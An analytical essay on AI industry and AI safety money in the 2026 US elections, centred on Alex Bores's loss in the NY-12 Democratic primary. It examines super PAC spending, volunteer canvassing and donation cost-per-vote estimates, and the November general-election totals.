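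Lasher's final margin was 4,303 votes, so Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Schlossberg received 11,719 votes, nearly three times the margin. New York's congressional primaries have no runoff or ranked ballot, so his supporters could not register a second choice, and nobody knows whether most of them preferred Lasher or Bores.

Lasher comfortably won the Upper West Side, his home territory. He also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to carry. Bores was strongest in the younger parts of the district and won Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown.

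Conway had raised $6.6 million by early June, more than any other candidate, but finished fifth with 6,588 votes, or about $1,000 raised per vote. Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, had raised less than a tenth as much and finished ahead of him.

### Did the attacks sink Bores or make him famous?

Leading the Future's ads could have made Bores lose the election. They only had to move 2% of the electorate from him to Lasher, and $8 million of television, mail and text messages might have done that. His rise in the polls is weak evidence against this, because almost every serious candidate gains as undecided voters choose, and he might have gained more without the attacks.

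Many observers thought the attacks helped Bores. Izaguirre wrote that the spending seemed to lift his campaign, and WYSU reported that all the ads, for and against him, mainly raised his profile. Carson said AI had made him "a national star". Their view is plausible because Bores began as a little-known assemblyman running against a Kennedy, and the attacks gave him news coverage and an enemy his voters disliked.

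The period before Public First entered the race offers the best evidence of the attacks' effect on their own. After about two months of attacks, Schoen Cooperman found Bores at 9%, well behind Schlossberg and Conway. Two weeks later, when Public First had only just entered the race, he was at 11%. Those numbers don't suggest that the attacks had made him popular, but Public Policy Polling found him at 20% that same week, and no poll from before the attacks is available for comparison.

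Lasher's rise is stronger evidence against the fame theory. He started almost level with Bores, at 8% to Bores's 9% in Schoen Cooperman's first poll and tied with him in GQR's. No AI super PAC attacked him, and he ended up four points ahead of Bores. An assemblyman with strong endorsements and a lot of money behind him could evidently go from single figures to first place in this race without attacks from the AI industry.

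But the decision to attack Bores also brought him allies, whatever the ads did to voters. Larsen said he got involved because of the threats. Public First existed to counter Leading the Future and would probably have supported Bores anyway because he wrote the RAISE Act, but it is hard to believe it would have spent $15 million on him if nobody had attacked him. He might then have faced Bloomberg's $10 million with little more than his own $3.7 million. Leading the Future's decision to target Bores probably helped him on balance, even if the ads themselves hurt him.

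A super PAC could estimate how many votes a mailing changed by leaving out a randomly chosen set of precincts and comparing their results with those of the precincts that received it. The same method would not work for television ads, which are the most expensive, because they reach the whole city at once.

### Did Anthropic's money cost him votes?

Carrick Flynn's supporters came to believe that outside money had made voters suspicious of him. Bores's opponents tried hard to make voters suspicious of Bores for the same reason, and Lasher, Schlossberg and Think Big all used the argument in the last weeks. Politicians usually repeat attacks they think are working, so this is some evidence that the attack worked. But Bores's opponents may also have had little else to say about a rival they agreed with.

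For this theory to explain the defeat, the money must have driven away more voters than $19 million of ads attracted. The available polls can't show whether it did, because the debates where his rivals attacked him over the money came after Emerson's poll. If the attack had been devastating, Bores would probably have done much worse against Lasher in June than he had in May, but he did only slightly worse. The attack may still have lost him a point or two that the ads then won back.

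Spending also has diminishing returns. The first million dollars may have made Bores known to voters, but the last few million probably reached households that had already seen a dozen ads about him. By then, each new ad may have done more to support his opponents' complaint than to win anyone over. If so, his allies would have done better to spend less, or to spend the money in February, when a third of voters were undecided and he was still fairly obscure.

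### Nadler, Bloomberg and the West Side

The more ordinary explanation is that Lasher had the better local coalition. The district's retiring congressman, the governor and a former mayor all supported him, and he came from the side of Manhattan whose candidate had beaten the other side's in 2022. These advantages were in place or easy to foresee before most of the AI money arrived. Rogelberg wrote that observers had expected Lasher to win, although some local journalists thought Bores was the front-runner by June.

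Lasher did not immediately jump in the polls after Nadler endorsed him. The endorsement came on February 9, the last day of Schoen Cooperman's first poll, and Lasher slipped from 8% to 6% in the firm's next one. Each poll sampled only 300 people, so a modest gain could easily have gone undetected. Endorsements may also matter more at the end of a campaign, when people who have paid little attention look for a reason to choose between two similar candidates. Emerson found almost a third of voters still undecided five weeks before the election.

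The map offers some support for this explanation. Lasher may have won the Upper West Side simply because he represented much of it. His strength on the Upper East Side is stronger evidence, because Bores was the assemblyman there and had Maloney's endorsement. The support of well-known Democrats is a plausible reason that Lasher won over voters outside his base, but so are Bloomberg's ads. Because Bloomberg gave Lasher both an endorsement and $10 million, nobody can separate the effect of his name from the effect of his money.

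Local support is the best explanation for why Lasher was competitive, and probably for why he was slightly ahead. But a 2% switch would have changed the winner, so Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's money, Think Big's attacks and voters' distrust of Anthropic could each have made the difference. A survey of the district's voters right after the primary, asking what they had heard about each candidate and why they voted as they did, would have helped narrow down the explanations.

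### Two supporters of the same law

On the eve of the vote, NOTUS described the primary as one of the purest tests of voters' views on AI in the 2026 elections. Bores had made AI more central to his campaign than other candidates had. He wanted to tax companies' use of AI, protect children from chatbots and make large developers disclose their safety testing. He told NOTUS he hoped people would learn that supporting strong regulation was "the winning electoral strategy".

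The primary was a poor test of whether voters want AI regulated, because those who opposed regulation had no obvious candidate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores did not. A voter who cared only about AI could have chosen Bores for leading the work on the law or Lasher for being stricter on data centres. According to Janssen, 84% of New Yorkers in a June 2025 poll supported the RAISE Act, so a serious candidate had little reason to campaign against it in a Democratic primary.

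Most of the Manhattan Democrats who voted were probably thinking about something other than AI regulation. The research firm Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people, although its importance had grown more than any other issue's, as Rogelberg reported. It would be misleading to claim that these voters rejected AI regulation by defeating Bores, and equally misleading to claim that three-quarters of them voted for it because Bores and Lasher together won 73.8% of the vote.

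Being the leading author of an AI law did not give Bores enough of an advantage to beat Lasher, who had only supported it. This conclusion is limited to a race in which an industry spent against Bores and most of the local establishment backed Lasher.

A week before the vote, Carson told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". He also told NOTUS that a very narrow loss for Bores would prove there was support for AI regulation, though he advised people not to read too much into the result. After Bores lost, Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, the tech industry group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". He has a point, because Public First had spent $15 million to elect Bores and would surely have called his victory a triumph. But Carson's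 statement about Lasher's views was accurate, and he made it before the vote.

Leading the Future could claim a more straightforward success, since it had promised to stop Bores and he lost. But its election-night statement did not mention Bores, according to Politico. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to argue that the network should have supported Bores, because Lasher's moratorium on data centres might do the industry more harm. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

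## The New York primary of June 2026: volunteers, canvassing and individual donors

AI safety supporters also helped Alex Bores without going through super PACs. They gave money directly to his campaign, talked to strangers on Manhattan street corners and messaged friends who lived in the district. Before the primary, two of them, Eric Neyman and Tom Smith, published estimates of how many votes a donation or an hour of canvassing would win him. Bores lost by 4,303 votes, and readers can compare the estimates with that margin and with experiments on earlier campaigns.

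### Giving the maximum on the first day

Neyman, an AI safety researcher, published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* on October 20, 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign. It asked readers to give the legal maximum of $7,000, that day if possible. Campaigns often announce their first-day totals, and unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look as if they can win. Early money could therefore bring Bores endorsements as well as ads. Neyman admitted that asking people for $7,000 on the day they first heard of a candidate was "a big, unfair ask".

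Bores could spend only half of a $7,000 donation on the primary, and donors would get the other half back if he lost. Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning, so he expected the second $3,500 to make the campaign look strong and then probably be refunded. The extra money no longer helped the campaign look strong after March 31, 2026, the last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary, and Neyman began recommending donations of $3,500 instead.

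Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. That is equivalent to about 27 donations of $7,000, and is about 5% of the $3.7 million his campaign had raised by early June. Staff at several AI safety organisations and at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that is Transformer's main donor, also gave.

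Outside groups spent about $19 million on Bores's side, but direct donations to a campaign can pay for things a super PAC cannot provide, such as the campaign's own staff. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates value control over their message and that an outside group's mistakes can hurt the candidate it supports. Federal law also entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to broadcasters' lowest advertising rates in the 45 days before a primary.

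### A canvassing shift, step by step

A volunteer group called Chorus for Bores ran many of the street shifts. Its *Weekday Canvassing (Morning)* invites people to meet at 8 a.m. at West 66th Street and Amsterdam Avenue, where the college student leading the canvassing would train them, hand out campaign material and assign each person a nearby area. Five people went to the shift, which was to run until 11 and be followed by a group lunch.

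Most Manhattan voters live in apartment buildings, so Bores's volunteers mostly canvassed on busy street corners instead of knocking on doors. Once early voting began, they also worked near polling sites. Chorus for Bores' *Early Voting Canvassing (Afternoon)*, for example, was a three-hour shift around First Avenue and 23rd Street.

A canvasser first has to find out whether a person who stops can vote in the race, because it is easy to spend ten minutes persuading someone who can't, such as a tourist. Only registered Democrats could vote in this primary, and the district covers only the part of Manhattan from roughly 17th Street to 100th Street.

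Canvassing conversations rarely require much expertise. Smith, who volunteered for Bores, wrote in *Gears for political races* (2026) that most voters wanted answers to the same few basic questions, or just wanted to see an enthusiastic young person supporting the candidate. He included a friend's accounts of successful conversations, with guesses at how each one changed the voter's chance of choosing Bores. One woman had heard about Bores's work at Palantir and his support from Anthropic. Ten minutes of explanation raised her chance from an estimated 10% to 60%. A man at a farmers' market thought the RAISE Act was too burdensome. After he heard what was in it, his estimated chance rose from 5% to 30%.

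The friend persuaded voters fastest by telling them that one of Trump's biggest donors was funding attacks on Bores. About half a dozen decided on the spot, usually within thirty seconds. He estimated the average change at 25 points.

If the voter seems supportive, the canvasser asks for contact details so that volunteers can remind her to vote once the polls open. Reminders matter because many people who like a candidate never vote. Smith said that more than 70% of people do not vote.

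### Messages to friends

Volunteers also contacted people they already knew. At an online session advertised in Chorus for Bores' *Friendbanking for Bores*, eight people listed their acquaintances in New York, discussed what to say, then sent messages and made calls together. The official campaign offered an app that compared a volunteer's phone contacts with the list of registered voters and showed which of them lived in the district.

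Smith thought a determined person could win two to four votes in the first few hours of contacting friends, and very sociable people could win more than ten. After that, most people run out of friends in the district, while a canvasser can keep finding strangers. Friends can also become volunteers. One canvasser, who had canvassed for about 40 hours, sent about 20 messages and recruited seven friends, who brought three more people. He estimated that he deserved credit for about five of the seven, since the others might have come anyway.

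### What voters would discuss on the street

A volunteer who lived in the district was surprised by how willing voters were to talk about AI. He had canvassed about 160 hours for various campaigns since 2020 and normally had to start with whatever the voter cared about and connect it to the candidate. In about five shifts for Bores that spring, roughly 90% of the voters he talked to had a full conversation with him about AI, including the risk that people could lose control of it. He urged other volunteers to bring up AI risk more often.

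Other participants in the online discussion doubted that this meant voters shared his fears. One objected that most people take "losing control" as a complaint about companies and employers. The canvasser replied that he never asked voters to agree that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment. He only wanted them to share his alarm, and then he described Bores's plans.

The people who stopped were also unlikely to be typical, because he chose the subject and anyone who found it boring or strange could keep walking. Most of the people who talked at length to another Bores volunteer had a grievance about some other issue, such as buffer zones. Some of the difference between the two volunteers' experiences was probably due to skill, since the other volunteer was canvassing for the first time.

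The 90% figure is decent evidence that educated Manhattan Democrats will discuss AI risk with a friendly stranger, but much weaker evidence that the subject wins votes. In a national poll by The Argument (2026), 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A canvasser could easily test the subject by tossing a coin before each conversation to decide whether to open with AI or with Trump's donors, then counting how many voters gave their contact details after each opening.

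### From conversations to votes

Smith estimated that a good canvasser in NY-12 gained Bores about a third of a net vote per hour and a weaker one about a tenth. A reply to his post gives the arithmetic. An average canvasser has about three meaningful conversations an hour. A typical conversation leaves an undecided voter with perhaps a 70% chance of preferring Bores to Lasher, a gain of 20 points if she started at 50%. The volunteers halved that gain, because she might not vote or might be overstating her change of mind, and got 0.1 votes per conversation, or 0.3 per hour.

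This calculation has two flaws that partly cancel out. First, a voter who moves toward Bores also moves away from Lasher, so a 20-point change is worth 0.4 net votes, not 0.2. Second, halving the result isn't enough if more than 70% of people don't vote. Suppose 30% of the people in these conversations vote and half of the apparent change is real. Each conversation is then worth 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.06 net votes, and an hour is worth 0.18. People who stop to discuss a primary are probably more likely to vote than most, so the true figure could be closer to Smith's.

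Whether canvassers changed voters' minds is much harder to verify. When Smith asked canvassers how many people they had persuaded, their casual answers averaged about one an hour. He cut that figure by two-thirds or more because voters tell canvassers what they want to hear, volunteers are optimistic and some of the voters would have chosen Bores anyway. These are good reasons to lower the estimate, but the size of the cut is a guess. The ballot is secret, so a canvasser never finds out whether a voter who seemed 60% convinced voted for Bores.

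Other volunteers gave similar figures. One with more than 40 hours of canvassing was 90% confident that the figure was between 0.1 and 0.8 votes an hour. The volunteer who talked to voters about AI counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour, and thought each made the voter at least 15 percentage points more likely to choose Bores. Halved as before, his estimate comes to at least 0.3 to 0.6 votes an hour. All of these estimates rest on the volunteers' own impressions of whether they persuaded people, so they could agree and still all be wrong in the same direction.

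### From votes to a chance of winning

An extra vote changes the result only if the race is extremely close. According to Smith, about 2% of open-seat primaries, excluding those in three states with unusual rules, end with a margin of 100 votes or fewer. For NY-12, he estimated that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, which implies a 1% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 250 votes without them.

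That estimate was reasonable. If possible margins follow a bell curve centred near a tie, the estimate implies a standard deviation of about 10,000 votes, or nine percentage points in a primary of 108,000 voters. Forecasts of House primaries are often off by that much, and many voters in this one were still undecided in mid-May. Smith's estimate also implies a 0.8% chance of a margin of 100 votes or fewer in either direction. This is lower than his 2% average, as expected in a high-turnout district.

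Smith's most ambitious example is 100 people handing out flyers for eight hours a day over two weeks, a total of 11,200 hours. At 0.3 votes an hour, they would gain Bores 3,360 votes. If every thousand votes added four percentage points to his chance of winning, that would raise it by about 13 points. Smith called this an unprecedented effort for a House race. Eight-hour days would also be exhausting. Bores's volunteers usually worked shifts of two to four hours, sometimes in temperatures above 90°F. With three-hour shifts, the same total would take 267 people every day for two weeks.

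Even that effort would have left Bores 943 votes behind. Closing the whole gap of 4,303 would have taken about 14,300 more hours at 0.3 net votes an hour, or 43,000 at the pessimistic rate of 0.1. The lower figure is equivalent to 128 people working Smith's two-week schedule. The five people at West 66th Street worked up to 15 hours between them. At Smith's rate, that would have gained four or five votes, so Bores would have needed more than 950 extra mornings like that one to close the gap.

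These totals describe what it would have taken to reverse a known result. Before the vote, nobody knew that the gap would be 4,303 votes, and a volunteer who worked 75 hours raised Bores's chance of winning by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that is worth two working weeks depends on how much good one thinks he would have done in Congress.

### What a $3,500 donation bought

Neyman also estimated the effect of donations. He expected the winning margin to be anywhere from zero to about 30 points, and a simple statistical model gave Bores a 1.45% chance of losing by less than one point. With 90,000 voters, the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was about 1.6%. Neyman assumed that a campaign in Manhattan had to spend $300 for each extra vote, so $300,000 would bring 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points. That is about $190,000 per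 percentage point.

He counted money given on the first day as 2.5 times as useful, because it would attract endorsements, and money given later in 2025 as twice as useful. He then subtracted about 10% because a richer Bores campaign might provoke more attacks from the AI industry's super PAC. The resulting estimates were $85,000 per point on the first day and $105,000 per point for the rest of the year. By his estimate, a first-day gift of $3,500 would add about 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,400 of changing the winner.

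Smith's figure is higher. He estimated that $3,500 gained Bores about 25 votes on the first day, which is 0.1 points at his rate of 250 votes per point. Neyman's vote estimate was similar, at 12 votes per $3,500, or about 26 with his multiplier and discount. But in October Neyman used a rate of 625 votes per point, because he did not yet know who else would run or whether Bores would be competitive. Smith was writing in June, after polls had shown Bores and Lasher almost level.

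| Action | Neyman's estimate | Smith's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 on the first day | 0.04 points | 25 votes, or 0.1 points |
| $3,500 late in the race | 5 votes, or just over 0.01 points (April) | 4 votes, or 0.016 points (June) |
| One hour of canvassing | 0.1 to 0.2 votes | 0.1 to 0.33 votes |
| Contacting friends | About 1 vote an hour | 2 to 4 votes in the first few hours |

By April, Neyman thought that spending $3,500 on ads and other outreach would gain five votes, down from 12. Bores had raised somewhat more than Neyman expected, and outside groups were spending far more, so each additional ad achieved less. Smith's late estimate of four votes for the same amount works out at $875 per vote.

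These figures can help someone choose between an hour of overtime and an hour of canvassing. Neyman recommended volunteering to anyone who valued their time at less than $100 an hour. Smith's higher estimate of canvassing's value raises that threshold to about $260. For many people the choice is already made, because they have donated the legal maximum and can only add time.

Smith illustrated the value of money with an example about snacks. He thought that if the campaign spent an extra $10 per person on food and cold drinks for 20 canvassers, they would stay longer and try harder, adding between them the equivalent of at least one more hour of good canvassing. At 0.3 votes an hour, the $200 of snacks would cost about $670 per vote. That is close to his estimate for donations, but it depends on the same unverified canvassing rate.

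Three weeks after the appeal, Michael Dickens checked Neyman's model in *Epistemic Spot Check* (Dickens, 2025). He approved of its structure but replaced Neyman's single numbers with ranges. His middle estimates for the cost of one point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, and he thought there was only an even chance that the true cost fell in that range. The weakest input was the cost of a vote. Neyman had started from a national figure of $100 that experts mentioned in conversation, then tripled it for New York. In 15 minutes of searching, Dickens found one academic estimate of $145 from general elections in the 1990s, and a study of campaign mail that implied a cost he thought too low to believe.

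Dickens also thought the 10% discount for provoking the super PAC, Leading the Future, was too small. He had no evidence for a better number, and it's not clear that donors provoked anything, since the group wanted to punish Bores for writing the RAISE Act. But the $8.1 million it spent against him shows that one opponent can outspend many individual donors. Matching it would take more than 2,300 people giving $3,500 each.

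None of these estimates includes the value of winning. Neyman guessed that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. Dickens pointed out that this effect is much harder to estimate than the cost of votes, and no election result could show whether Neyman was right.

### What experiments say about canvassing

Randomised experiments work well for measuring turnout, because public records show who voted. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000), by Alan Gerber and Donald Green, reports an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Visits raised turnout by roughly nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached, while phone calls had no detectable effect. Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. In the 2015 edition of their book *Get Out the Vote*, Green and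 Gerber estimated an average of about one extra vote for every 15 people reached at the door.

At that rate, a volunteer would have to reach four or five Bores supporters an hour to gain 0.3 votes through turnout alone. This is plausible for someone working through a list of known supporters just before the election, but less so for a volunteer on a street corner in April, who has to find the supporters first and talks to them two months before they can vote.

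Persuading voters is harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in general elections was zero. A Democrat who meets a canvasser in October has usually known for years which party she will vote for.

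But that reason does not apply in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party, and Kalla and Broockman found more signs of persuasion in the few experiments on primaries and ballot measures. NY-12 was especially promising for persuasion because it had several little-known candidates who agreed on most issues. Kalla and Broockman's results are therefore consistent with Smith's estimate of 0.3 votes an hour, but don't confirm it. They also found that when early contact persuaded people, the effect usually faded before election day. If that happened in Manhattan, the volunteers' conversations in April did much less to win votes than those in June.

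Longer conversations may have more lasting effects. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes changed some people's attitudes toward transgender people for at least three months. Those canvassers asked people to reflect on their own experiences, which is different from explaining a candidate's record, and the study measured attitudes rather than votes.

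*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that television ads had larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues (2011) persuaded a Texas governor's campaign to let them randomise where and when its ads ran. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, they reported strong effects that mostly disappeared within a week or two. Both results suggest that ads can move votes in a House primary, especially in the final days. They also fit Neyman's view that the main advantage of early money is its effect on endorsements, because the effect of an ad bought in October would have faded long before June.

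### The Iowa Senate primary

Smith's main evidence that spending wins votes in primaries was Iowa's Democratic Senate primary, held three weeks before New York's. By Smith's account, Zach Wahls had led Josh Turek by about 15 points. A super PAC then spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who took a 20-point lead and won by about 25. Smith calculated that the spending had changed the margin by 75,000 votes, or roughly $130 per net vote. To allow for other causes, he raised his best estimate to $200 per net vote.

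The basic facts are right. Roll Call's *In Iowa, Hinson-Turek matchup set for November* (2026) reports that VoteVets, a group that backs veterans and their allies, spent $9.7 million on Turek. He won by 62.6% to 37.4% in the unofficial count, according to States Newsroom's *Rep. Josh Turek wins U.S. Senate primary race against Sen. Zach Wahls* (2026). Valley News Today's *Josh Turek wins nomination for Senate seat* reports that he led by more than 47,000 votes with about 85% of the vote counted. That suggests a total of about 213,000 votes, so a 35-point change would indeed be about 75,000 votes.

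Wahls's early lead may have been smaller than Smith thought. NRSC's *Iowa Democrat Senate Primary* (2026), a February poll for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, had him ahead by 30% to 23%. In polls published by VoteVets (2026), he led by nine points in mid-March and trailed by 20 in late April. That 29-point change is about 62,000 votes, which raises the cost to $157 per net vote. VoteVets had an interest in showing that its ads worked, but Turek's large victory makes its April poll believable.

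The speed of the change is the best reason to think the ads caused it. Turek gained 23 points in six weeks, just after VoteVets began its campaign, and Smith knew of no other dramatic event that could explain it. But about 40% of voters had not chosen either man in March, and some of them would have moved to Turek anyway. National Democrats also seemed to favour him. The party's Senate campaign committee promoted one of his events, although Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, did not publicly endorse anyone. If the ads caused half of the 29-point change, each net vote cost $315.

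Smith also picked a race in which the money appeared to work. Carrick Flynn lost badly in 2022 despite having about 90% of the money, counting outside spending. A participant in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* applied a political scientist's model of how fundraising predicts victory and found that this share gave Flynn roughly an 85% chance of winning. An estimate based on Iowa alone is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

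The Iowa price doesn't apply to Manhattan, as Smith recognised. At $130 per net vote, the $19 million spent on Bores's side would have improved his margin by 146,000 votes, in a primary where 107,890 people voted. At Smith's own late price of $875, it would have improved his margin by about 21,700. If the $18 million that helped Lasher was equally effective, it would have cancelled nearly all of that gain, leaving Bores about 1,100 votes better off than if neither side had spent anything. Individual donors had no comparable opposition on the street, which is one reason canvassing may have remained effective when ads did not.

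### When extra volunteers stop helping

Smith argued that canvassing in NY-12 had almost no diminishing returns at the scale volunteers could reach. The district has about a thousand blocks, so one canvasser for every 20 blocks would mean 50 on the street at any time, which would require about 100 people to allow for breaks. He doubted that voters would tire of that many canvassers. Volunteers at the less promising corners reported almost as many votes per hour as volunteers elsewhere, except those at the best corners.

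A volunteer for the Greens in Australia disagreed. Their data from Brisbane suggested that canvassing in the inner city had reached its limit with fewer than 100 volunteers, and that having more than two people hand out voting instructions at a polling place added nothing. The Greens mainly knocked on doors and recorded each conversation, then compared local results with the number of volunteers. This is better evidence than a canvasser's impressions, but parties send volunteers where they expect them to be useful, so the comparison can't separate the volunteers' effect from differences between areas. The volunteer also had a "fairly dismal opinion" of the data analysis in Australian politics.

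Voting is also compulsory in Australia, so a volunteer in Brisbane can help only by changing people's minds, while one in Manhattan can also get supporters to the polls. The Greens' experience is therefore a warning mainly about trying to persuade voters.

The number of voters in NY-12 would eventually have limited canvassing, though five volunteers on a weekday morning were far from that limit. Smith's 100 people would have about 33,600 meaningful conversations in two weeks. If each were with a different person who went on to vote, they would reach almost a third of the electorate. By the end, they would be meeting many people who had already talked to a Bores volunteer or made up their minds, and the 0.3 rate would surely fall.

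### Career costs of giving publicly

Many AI safety researchers worried about making political donations because all but the smallest are public. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was illegally rejecting some job applicants for disloyalty, probably including some who had donated to Democrats. People who want safer AI often want to work in government, so donating to Bores could keep them out of jobs where their knowledge would help.

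*Considerations around career costs of political donations* advises students who are unsure about their careers, and anyone seriously considering policy work under a Republican administration, not to donate to politics at all. It makes an exception for people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and don't want to be political appointees under Democrats, advising them to give only to Republicans. The author, who had a technical background, consulted about seven policy experts, who disagreed with each other about many of the details.

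Neyman concluded that donating was probably right for most technical researchers, who are unlikely to seek federal jobs, but a close call for people in AI governance. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* argues against small donations because the amount has little effect on whether a hiring official sees the donor as a Democrat. A $50 donation may therefore hurt the donor's job prospects nearly as much as a $3,500 one, while winning far fewer votes. A commenter thought the threshold should be higher than $100 for people pursuing policy careers. Someone who has already donated to Democrats risks much less by giving again.

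Critics thought these fears were exaggerated. One noted that JD Vance had wondered whether Trump was "America's Hitler" and later became his vice president. Another participant answered that people working in government had told him officials were checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. Vance's case is a poor guide for ordinary applicants, because he had years to win Trump's trust in person, while an official screening hundreds of applications may only have time to search a donor's name.

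A donor can stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, but *Considerations around career costs of political donations* estimates that such a gift is less than a fifth as effective at helping a particular candidate. Volunteers mostly avoid public disclosure, since campaigns do not report unpaid canvassers to the FEC. For a student who hoped to work in government, canvassing on the street for a few Saturdays was probably a better way to help Bores than donating, though someone might still post photographs of the student online.

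### After the loss

Smith predicted that many of the people he had persuaded to help would feel let down and stop listening to him about elections if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more. He thought they would be wrong to react this way, because a clear loss was always likely and the case for helping did not depend on the result.

He was right about that. Shortly before the vote, he roughly agreed with betting markets that gave Bores a 38% chance of winning. Together with his figure of 250 votes per point, those odds imply an expected loss of about 3,000 votes, with an uncertainty of nearly 10,000 in either direction. The actual loss, by 4,303 votes, fits that forecast well. It would fit almost equally well if canvassing had no effect, because volunteers probably changed the margin by hundreds of votes, or a few thousand at most, which is too few to detect given that uncertainty. A narrow win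 would not have proved Smith's estimates either.

Accounts written after the primary contain little evidence about the volunteers. Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, credited the industry's attacks, telling Axios that the backlash against Leading the Future had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". A commenter who had talked to voters in the district wrote that Bores did better than Lasher in markedly progressive precincts but did not get the surge of young voters he needed, while Lasher's supporters turned out in greater numbers. If the commenter is right, reminding supporters to vote was the right priority, and the volunteers either reached too few people or had too little effect on those they reached.

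A future campaign could find out which with an experiment. Suppose its canvassers collect contact details from 3,000 supporters, and it randomly chooses half of them to receive a personal reminder from the volunteer they met. After the election, public records will show how many people in each half voted. A sample of that size is probably large enough to detect a five-point difference in turnout. The campaign would have to withhold 1,500 reminders, and if reminders raised turnout by five points, it would lose about 75 votes. By Smith's figures, that would lower its chance of winning by less than a third of a percentage point.

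## The general election of November 2026

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. At least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed parties, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They included a Senate seat in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of that money went into primaries, and the two main networks spent little on the close races that decided control of Congress.

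### Why the money went quiet

By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, less than it had spent against Alex Bores alone, although its network held $34 million. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

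Sledge's explanation is that public anger about data centres and jobs had made the industry's help a liability. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, so Claypool had an interest in saying this, but opposition to local data centres did rise by 12 points between spring and summer in Annenberg's surveys.

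The Bores race probably discouraged the network too. Its attacks had prompted others to spend more than twice as much supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law. Shortly after the primary, a person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate the same way, according to a press report reposted by Encode, an AI safety group. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat because "they know they were not responsible for it". Calvin couldn't know that, and the network's leaders may have kept quiet because they wanted people to forget an unpopular campaign.

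The network finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent, so a shortage of money was not the problem, though Greg Brockman's decision to withhold a second $25 million may have made the network more careful.

Public anger cannot fully explain the focus on primaries, because Public First also concentrated on them and its position was popular. It spent about $15 million supporting Bores alone. A million dollars can make an unknown candidate competitive in a primary, but in a general election most voters follow their party, and the parties' own committees are already buying ads in the close races. A network that wants allies in both parties also makes enemies if it helps one party take a seat from the other. Leading the Future said that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore "a broad coalition" (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). By then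 it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Supporting members of both parties who hold safe seats fits that aim, but it is also an easy way to get a high win rate.

Two newer groups made AI the subject of their ads, while the two main networks' ads largely avoided it, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). The super PAC Guardrails Alliance and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, partly from tech workers and teachers' unions. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans in battleground districts.

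### What the published totals count

The $79 million comes from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, and covers both sides of the AI dispute. Transformer's tracker, which follows a different set of committees, had reached $72.3 million by November 6. In *The AI factions*, a guide for the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) divides that total into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million, or about 61%, from groups that want stronger safeguards. This split hardly fits the common description of the election as an attempt by the AI industry to buy Congress.

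In mid-October, Curi had reported a higher figure for the safety side, $48 million spent by AI safety groups and individual donors. That analysis included donations from individual researchers, which a count of super PAC spending leaves out.

White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a much larger figure that combines AI with cryptocurrency. In a later analysis, White put crypto's share at $170 million, or 68%, which leaves about $80 million for AI. News reports that attribute the whole $250 million to "tech" or "AI" roughly triple the real figure for AI.

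White's tally of wins and losses has the same problem. The morning after the election, she reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. White writes in *Election results* that her tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party.

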